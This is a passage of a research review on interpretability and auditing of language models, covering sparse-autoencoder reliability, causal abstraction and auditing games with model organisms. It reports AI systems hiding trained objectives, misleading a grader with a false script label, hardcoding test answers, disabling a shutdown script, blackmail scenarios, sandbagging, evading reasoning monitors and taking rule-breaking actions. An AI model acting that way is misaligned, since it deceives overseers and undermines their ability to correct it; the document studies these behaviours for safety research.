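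Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good labels, so a single training run probably misses readable features that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap, but using more features reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model uses.

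Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found less cause for concern about features changing between training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. The researchers then tested the effect of removing each kind of feature from the reconstructions. Because unstable features activate less often, they removed four for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged GPT-2's predictions far more.

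Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. The triangle of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows how this can happen. Rotating it by 60 degrees gives a second triangle whose directions are all at least 60 degrees from those of the first, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.5. Under the 0.7 rule the two dictionaries share no features, even though they cover the same plane. If the activations are spread evenly over that plane, both dictionaries reconstruct them equally well, so training doesn't favor either one. In that case the plane is a real part of the network, but the choice of directions within it is arbitrary.

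This explanation probably accounts for some of the instability, but the shared region is large. The unstable features effectively used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so two runs agreeing on that region isn't a very specific finding.

### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank", which a larger SAE may split into one feature for investment banks and another for river banks. The larger dictionary is more detailed, but neither is wrong.

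*Feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described, is more harmful. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" also encodes the starting S. The SAE's training objective encourages this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and what is specific to "short" along (0, 1), so that "short" produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE with exactly these two directions needs both features at strength 1 and incurs an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second feature instead points along (1, 1), scaled to length 1, it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$, and the error is still 0.

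Even where a correct decomposition exists, training can move away from it. Anyone who used the first feature to find words starting with S would miss "short", even though the feature's label and strongest examples would look correct. Researchers can catch these misses by training a linear probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the feature doesn't.

### Unexplained error and random baselines

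Dictionaries also leave part of each activation unexplained. The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built from transcoders matched the original model's top prediction on only half of the prompts. Barez and colleagues point out that this was a fairly small model, tested on short texts like those the transcoders were trained on. The unexplained part could be rarer features that a larger dictionary would include, or structure that isn't made of sparse directions. Only the second would count against the existence of a readable decomposition.

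Good scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't establish that a network has a set of parts to recover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse at preserving the language model's predictions. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points did about as well as fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better. When probes could use five features at a time, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% behind fully trained SAEs.

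Researchers have also randomised the network instead of the SAE. Heap and others, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got features with plausible labels. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so a feature can track a word or a phrase. A readable feature may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

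Reconstruction scores and sensible labels are weak evidence of readable parts if a random baseline can achieve them too. But none of this shows that trained networks lack such parts. Nanda and colleagues established that the modular addition network has them by replacing its activations with formulas and removing everything else.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Like the sum network, it computes exclusive or, but it was trained rather than written by hand and has two hidden layers of three units each.

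The researchers searched for explanations of the network in two ways. First, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all their test inputs. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Second, they wrote two algorithms for the exclusive-or function and looked for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements that passed every causal test, including some for each algorithm.

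The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The first method typically found 38 when each hidden layer had two units and 910,000 when each had five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Language models have to use their capacity for much more, but nobody can search one exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

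The first method's test is lenient, though. Suppose we run the sum network and the difference network side by side, add their outputs, and read any total above 0.5 as "yes". The total is always 0 or 2. Each half gives the right answers alone, so the test accepts each one as a circuit, with its own algorithm, even though the whole network uses both. Removing one half lowers a total of 2 to 1, which still counts as "yes". Researchers would notice that half's contribution if they measured the size of the output instead of counting correct answers. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out, which would presumably eliminate many of the 45,543.

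With a fixed and demanding criterion, a search for a network's parts can have only one answer, even in a language model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the information needed to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, the smallest such set had three of the 144 heads. In each of five models with the same architecture, exactly one pair of heads was enough, but finding the only such pair doesn't establish what its heads compute.

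In the same study, 30 recurrent networks all tracked perfectly whether they had received an odd or even number of ones, but they used different circuits to do it. The smallest circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This counts against the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different models, though only for one simple task.

### When a network implements an algorithm

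Many researchers use *causal abstraction* to define precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The central idea, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is that the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that they agree on ordinary inputs and also when someone changes an intermediate step. Comparing them requires an *alignment*, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network and translates that part's activations into values of the variable.

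Suppose an algorithm for the sum network computes two variables, whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs "yes" if the first is true and the second is false. We align the first variable with $h_1$ and the second with $h_2$, count each as true if its unit is above 0, and read a network output above 0 as "yes". We then run the algorithm and the network on (1, 0), but replace the second variable and $h_2$ with their values from a run on (1, 1). The algorithm outputs "no". The network has $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$, so its output is −1, which is also a "no". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree, which is 100% here.

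In larger networks, variables rarely line up with single neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and rotate back. They train the rotation so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

A rotation is a linear mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that one can then match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

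- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The sum network shows why the second assumption matters. The difference network's algorithm works out whether $x_1$ is on alone and whether $x_2$ is on alone. No mapping can find these two variables in the sum network, because its hidden state is the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But if we add the unused unit $h_3$, which copies $x_1$, each of the four inputs has its own hidden state. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then use $h_3$ to look up which input was on. When a researcher changes "$x_1$ alone" from true to false, the mapping can translate this into whichever hidden state gives the answer the algorithm requires. The interchange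 intervention accuracy is then 100% for an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Language models resemble this second version, since in principle their activations preserve the whole prompt.

Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Their algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the giver is named first or second. With a flexible mapping, the accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a separate experiment on a small network, though, even flexible mappings did no better than chance for one of the three algorithms, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a match.

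### Narrowing the choice

One reply is to allow only simple mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would expect if they tracked something real. But this restriction is right only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and some features are known to be stored in other ways. Linear mappings may miss such variables, while more complicated mappings may find algorithms that aren't there, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. As with probes, researchers could control for this by fitting the same kind of mapping to a copy of the network with random weights and counting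 only the difference in accuracy.

Requiring a mapping to predict results on new inputs relies less on assumptions about how networks store information. The flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names had not appeared in training, so the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

It is hard to choose between explanations by preferring the shortest. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an entirely different candidate should be rejected for having one more node. The preference does help in extreme cases if the explanation includes the mapping that locates the algorithm's variables in the network. An algorithm with one variable is short, but if locating that variable takes an eight-layer network,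 the whole explanation is not. Researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy must improve to justify a more complicated mapping.

Researchers can also change what they train so that fewer answers are possible. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from features that had recurred across many seeds, and these rebuilt activations about as well as ordinary ones. A more radical option is to change the network. A sparse dictionary is provably recoverable if its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but superposition prevents them from being so. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tuned a language model together with an SAE while keeping the directions perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description, but, as with weight-sparse transformers, it describes the altered model, not the original.

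Finally, one can accept that a network has several correct descriptions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For the sum network, "at least one input but not both" is a coarser version of "count the inputs and subtract 2 if both are on". Only the second description covers inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), but the two don't conflict. The two triangles in the plane don't conflict either, since anyone can convert one set of coordinates into the other.

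The algorithms of the sum and difference networks do conflict, because they predict different results when someone changes an intermediate step. Having several descriptions is harmless if people can translate between them. If they can't, researchers need an intervention for which the descriptions predict different results.

### Taking in the result

People might be unable to understand even a unique decomposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks use to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. It doesn't cover what a network has merely memorised.

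The evidence that people can recover a network's parts comes mostly from small networks. The algorithm for modular addition fits on a page, but it comes from a network that does only that task. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million features that ever activated. Reading their labels at five seconds each would take nearly two years without a break, and the labels would not show how the features connect. A smaller dictionary is easier to read but explains less of each activation. A larger one depends more on the random seed used in training, judging by the overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured.

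Paulo and Belrose suggest dividing activation space into broad categories, then dividing those into narrower ones. For example, someone investigating refusals could follow one branch and ignore the rest. That would make it manageable to study a single question, but it wouldn't rule out hidden influences from the other branches.

### Do a predictor's concepts have to be the network's own?

Steinhardt's case for learned predictors avoids much of this trouble, because he values sparse features for being easy to inspect and doesn't need them to be the network's own units. On this view, it hardly matters if two training runs produce different lists of concepts, as long as people can read each list and use it to predict what the model will do. A predictive concept decoder (PCD) learns its dictionary much as a TopK autoencoder does, so its concepts probably vary with the seed too.

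The objection is that this approach no longer claims to describe the mechanism. A list of concepts that merely predicts the output may not match any of the network's intermediate steps, so it can lack what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. This matters in untested situations, where accounts that fit familiar behaviour equally well can give different answers, as the sum and difference networks do for the input (0.5, 0.5).

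But requiring concepts to be the network's own may be too strong. If a network has no single privileged set of units, then full reverse engineering can't meet that requirement either. A more reasonable requirement is that changing the activations along a concept's direction has the effects that the explanation predicts, on both later layers and the output, for inputs not used in training. A concept that passes this test describes part of the mechanism, even if its boundaries would be slightly different after another training run. Researchers can't tell by inspection alone whether a concept does this or only helps to predict behaviour. If it only helps to predict behaviour, it may be useful for monitoring, but they shouldn't cite it as the reason for what the model did.

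The test is fairly easy to carry out on a PCD because each of its concepts corresponds to one direction. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are more vulnerable to the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are both built from large language models and can together act as a very flexible mapping. When researchers change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and the rhyme changes too, the mapping may be partly responsible. However, the NLA's training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their mappings specifically to make the swaps succeed.

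The control with random weights would be useful for all learned predictors. If researchers trained a predictor on the activations of an untrained network with random weights, it could answer questions only by using traces of the input text and its own knowledge.

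## Does internal evidence show what behaviour does not?

A control with random weights can show whether a predictor uses anything the network has learned, but not whether anybody needs the predictor, because people also learn a lot about a model by talking to it. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust to a model that only pretends to be aligned. Internal evidence should therefore help most with models that hide something, and researchers have trained such models to test this.

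### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a hidden behaviour or goal into a model, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers call a model built for this kind of test a *model organism*.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large auditing game in 2025. Their model secretly does whatever it expects to score well with reward models, which rate answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that lists 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some of the biases are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

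Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two techniques from that work. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and in the other, it continues raw text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may reveal it in these other settings. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in auditing this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Someone who can search that data may simply find the invented study, so the teams' success is weak evidence for tools that read activations.

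Human teams can investigate the same model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, language models that investigate another model with a set of tools. These agents could solve the same case with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on that model's own data, but not with an SAE whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text.

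Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs avoid this problem. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model represents its odd habits as documented biases of reward models. The percentages in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

| Training data the agent could search | Result |
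|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% success with an NLA, under 3% without |
| Pretraining data, including the invented documents | Searching did well by itself, and the NLA gave no benefit |
| All training data | More success with an NLA than without |

When the agent succeeds without training data, it typically asks for a recipe, notices the chocolate and applies the NLA to the reply. Some of the resulting texts describe the chocolate as a known reward model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model bias in general, so it didn't reliably help under any condition. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found either. It mainly helped them connect the habits to a common cause, which is hard to do from behaviour alone because chocolate and doctors have nothing obvious in common.

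Even with the NLA, at least 85% of the runs without training data failed. The conditions also favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study, although a real auditor could also start from a copy of the model being audited. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. NLAs at a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended an older grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals. That seems fair, since the old rubric had undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

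### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Tests on a single model organism can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, either by imitating answers that hid the behaviour or through a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

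An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
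| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many different prompts and collects the replies. None of the three best tools looks inside the model.

Internal tools helped with some models but not others. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents and had learned by imitation not to confess it, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. When it had learned the behaviour from example conversations instead, success stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These models confess least, so auditors would need the tools most for them.

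Part of the problem is how agents use the tools, so a better agent might get more out of them. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents then wasted time on these false admissions. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but doesn't help the agent that receives it.

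Even when internal evidence reveals the answer, other methods may reveal it too. One model learned from documents to be sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. Ordinary chat uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in 8, and an activation oracle in 14. Two of the tools with a helper model uncovered it in 15.

### When a model can explain itself

Internal tools can also seem more useful than they are if nobody has questioned the model properly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and control for it by deciding in advance what a model will say about itself. They trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten listed attributes. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some were not trained to explain it, and the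 rest learned to cite attributes the rule doesn't use. An agent received ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 others.

There is a limit to how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the decision on a new case $X$. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy from $W$ satisfies

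$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^*(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, in natural units, that the tool adds to everything else. If it adds 0.02 units, accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already settles every decision, the gain is zero. A real agent isn't a perfect predictor and can gain more than this, since a tool may make information easier to use without adding any.

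When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods estimate how much a small change to each attribute would shift the model between "yes" and "no". The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because the outputs of these tools mostly reflected which attributes and values were in the prompt, while the gradients tracked which ones affected the decision.

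Damage to the models may explain part of this result, and the same tools might do better on undamaged ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models and found that the training had damaged them. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. After the models were retrained with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. In another collection of 19 model organisms, the success of the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.

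### Does the model suspect a test?

Some hidden states, such as an unstated suspicion of being tested, make behavioural tests less reliable. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA's text about its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, good behaviour in the test may then be weak evidence of how the model would behave in real situations.

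A model's suspicion that it is being tested is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, but the question might lead it to put together clues it had ignored while answering, and it might not answer honestly. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't help either, since the model may not have recognised the prompt as a test.

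Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated an NLA text for each token and used a language model to grade whether the text referred to a test. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if at least one of the 50 texts referred to a test. Two of the researchers labelled 186 texts by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 97%.

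That agreement would be too low if the grader's errors were spread evenly across texts. A grader that wrongly flagged 3% of texts would flag at least one of 50 texts in $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. But the method flagged under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai, so the grader must wrongly flag ordinary text much less than 3% of the time.

The researchers couldn't check the results directly, so they changed conditions that ought to make the model more or less suspicious. They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. It also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never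 wrote that it suspected a test.

Next, they steered the model towards or away from representations of being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rates fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

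Much of this evidence is consistent with text inversion. Exam questions and realistic requests look different, so a verbalizer that detected only the prompt's style would produce the same pattern. One text counted as evidence of awareness mentioned "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions". MMLU is an exam benchmark, and a model could represent its format without representing that it is being tested. Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but it adds a strong signal that the verbalizer may detect even if the model never produces that signal by itself.

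The blackmail test is another reason for caution, because the NLA texts showed less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing. A sample of fifty tokens out of several thousand can easily miss a sentence in which the model expresses that awareness, but even the NLA texts for tokens next to such a sentence didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions with each other, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

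### A model that marks its suspicion

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 90 million tokens of invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. At first the model also discussed this at length in its reasoning, so they trained it further on transcripts edited to remove the discussion but keep the sign in the answer.

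The sign does vary with what the model has been told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, rising to 94.3% when the system prompt said this was an evaluation. Without that statement, it appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions and in 14.8% of real chat conversations.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether other methods could predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle, all built on the original model so that they couldn't learn what the sign means. None predicted it reliably. The researchers consider this an easy test because the organism relies on conspicuous cues.

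The sign is an imperfect label, however, because its absence doesn't prove that the model suspected nothing. On scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt said it was an evaluation. The organism also reacts mainly to exam-style questions, whereas safety researchers worry more about models that recognise a realistic scenario as a test. Still, the result is a serious warning to anyone who relies on these methods, and it would be good to know whether an NLA does better.

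### What developers have done with it

Anthropic already uses internal evidence in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes on new models' capabilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness that the model didn't express and tested the effect of suppressing the representations involved. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of third-party notes on the card, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Readers can consider this when deciding how much to trust the results of those tests.

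During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. NLA texts described the line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, so the NLA wasn't needed to catch the violation. The NLA's text added a motive, which helps because a false label could also be a careless mistake. But claims about motives are the hardest part of an NLA's text to check. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that other interpretability tools found features related to concealment and manipulation while the model carried out forbidden actions. This makes the NLA's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't confirm what the model was doing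 in this script.

SAEs take much less compute to run than NLAs, so they are also useful for monitoring training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes an automated pipeline that selected features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and used them to monitor samples of training transcripts.

Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware of breaking the rules when it does. If this is right, clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent such actions.

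The practical effects so far have mostly been in diagnosis. For example, researchers used NLA texts to find the training data that made Opus 4.6 switch languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include their measure of evaluation awareness in future audits, but they don't describe a case where an NLA's findings delayed or stopped a release.

Developers also need to know whether a whole audit would catch a dangerous model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, and the auditor identified all three without flagging either of the harmless ones. But these three had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so this was the case in which behavioural evidence should work best.

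### Reading what the model writes

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the main alternative to examining their internals. It needs no special training, and a monitor can read all of the reasoning instead of 50 sampled tokens. Reading the reasoning was enough for Google DeepMind's team to find out why Gemini was disabling its shutdown script. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI credits the practice with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, but that several of them called it "fragile" in a 2025 paper.

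In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the model that read only transcripts did better on average than the activation oracle, even though the researchers had the assistant answer without written reasoning to make monitoring harder.

The obvious weakness is that a model may leave out what matters. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude:

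| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The answers the models gave afterwards suggest that the newer one was more aware of being tested, although they don't show what either model had noticed at the time. Someone who read only what the models wrote earlier would have concluded that the newer one was less aware.

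In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model's system card as describing a "substantial decrease", with significantly lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI states in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It also states that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

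OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense if a model has to write down the intermediate steps of a hard problem to solve it, because it then can't easily leave them out. As models learn to do more without writing down the steps, they could hide more tasks.

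This trend makes internal evidence more valuable but not easier to get. If the written steps disappeared, people would need to find the algorithm that connects many activations, and an NLA describes only a single activation. Attribution graphs come closer to showing that algorithm, but they still leave large gaps.

### When it is worth looking inside

An auditor looking for behaviour that shows up in ordinary replies, such as flattery or self-promotion, should start by talking to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found such behaviour reliably with chat alone. Counting words is also a good first step for detecting many concepts in a text, because it worked nearly as well as the best methods in AxBench.

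Looking inside a model makes more sense when its text leaves something out. Activation oracles have found words that models were trained to conceal, and a PCD revealed hints that Llama denied using, though other explanations remain for some of those results. Auditors may also see a behaviour but not its cause, as with the recipes. Sometimes a model's behaviour is deliberately uninformative. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors could not identify models that underperformed on purpose from their outputs alone. A linear probe can be worth running even when the text contains the answer, if it is cheaper than having another model read every conversation.

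These recommendations rest on experiments that rarely compare the strongest methods with each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs, data search and conversation. Nobody has yet reported a comparison between an NLA and the prompting tools that performed best on AuditBench's 56 models, with equal computing for each. Because NLAs need so much computing, that condition could change the ranking.

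The evaluation-awareness results still need a control in which a model writes descriptions from the text alone. If those descriptions mentioned tests as often as the NLA's did in each condition, the NLA's rates would reflect how much the text resembles a test, not how the model being studied interpreted it.

False alarms also deserve more attention. AuditBench allows ten guesses and all its models have hidden behaviours, so an agent loses nothing by suspecting every model. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a tool that always suggests a sinister motive would do more harm than good. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, but that is far too few to estimate how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model.

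Almost all of these model organisms acquired their secrets through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Misalignment that developed gradually over ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find there. But it might also affect behaviour in so many situations that people would notice it without interpretability tools.
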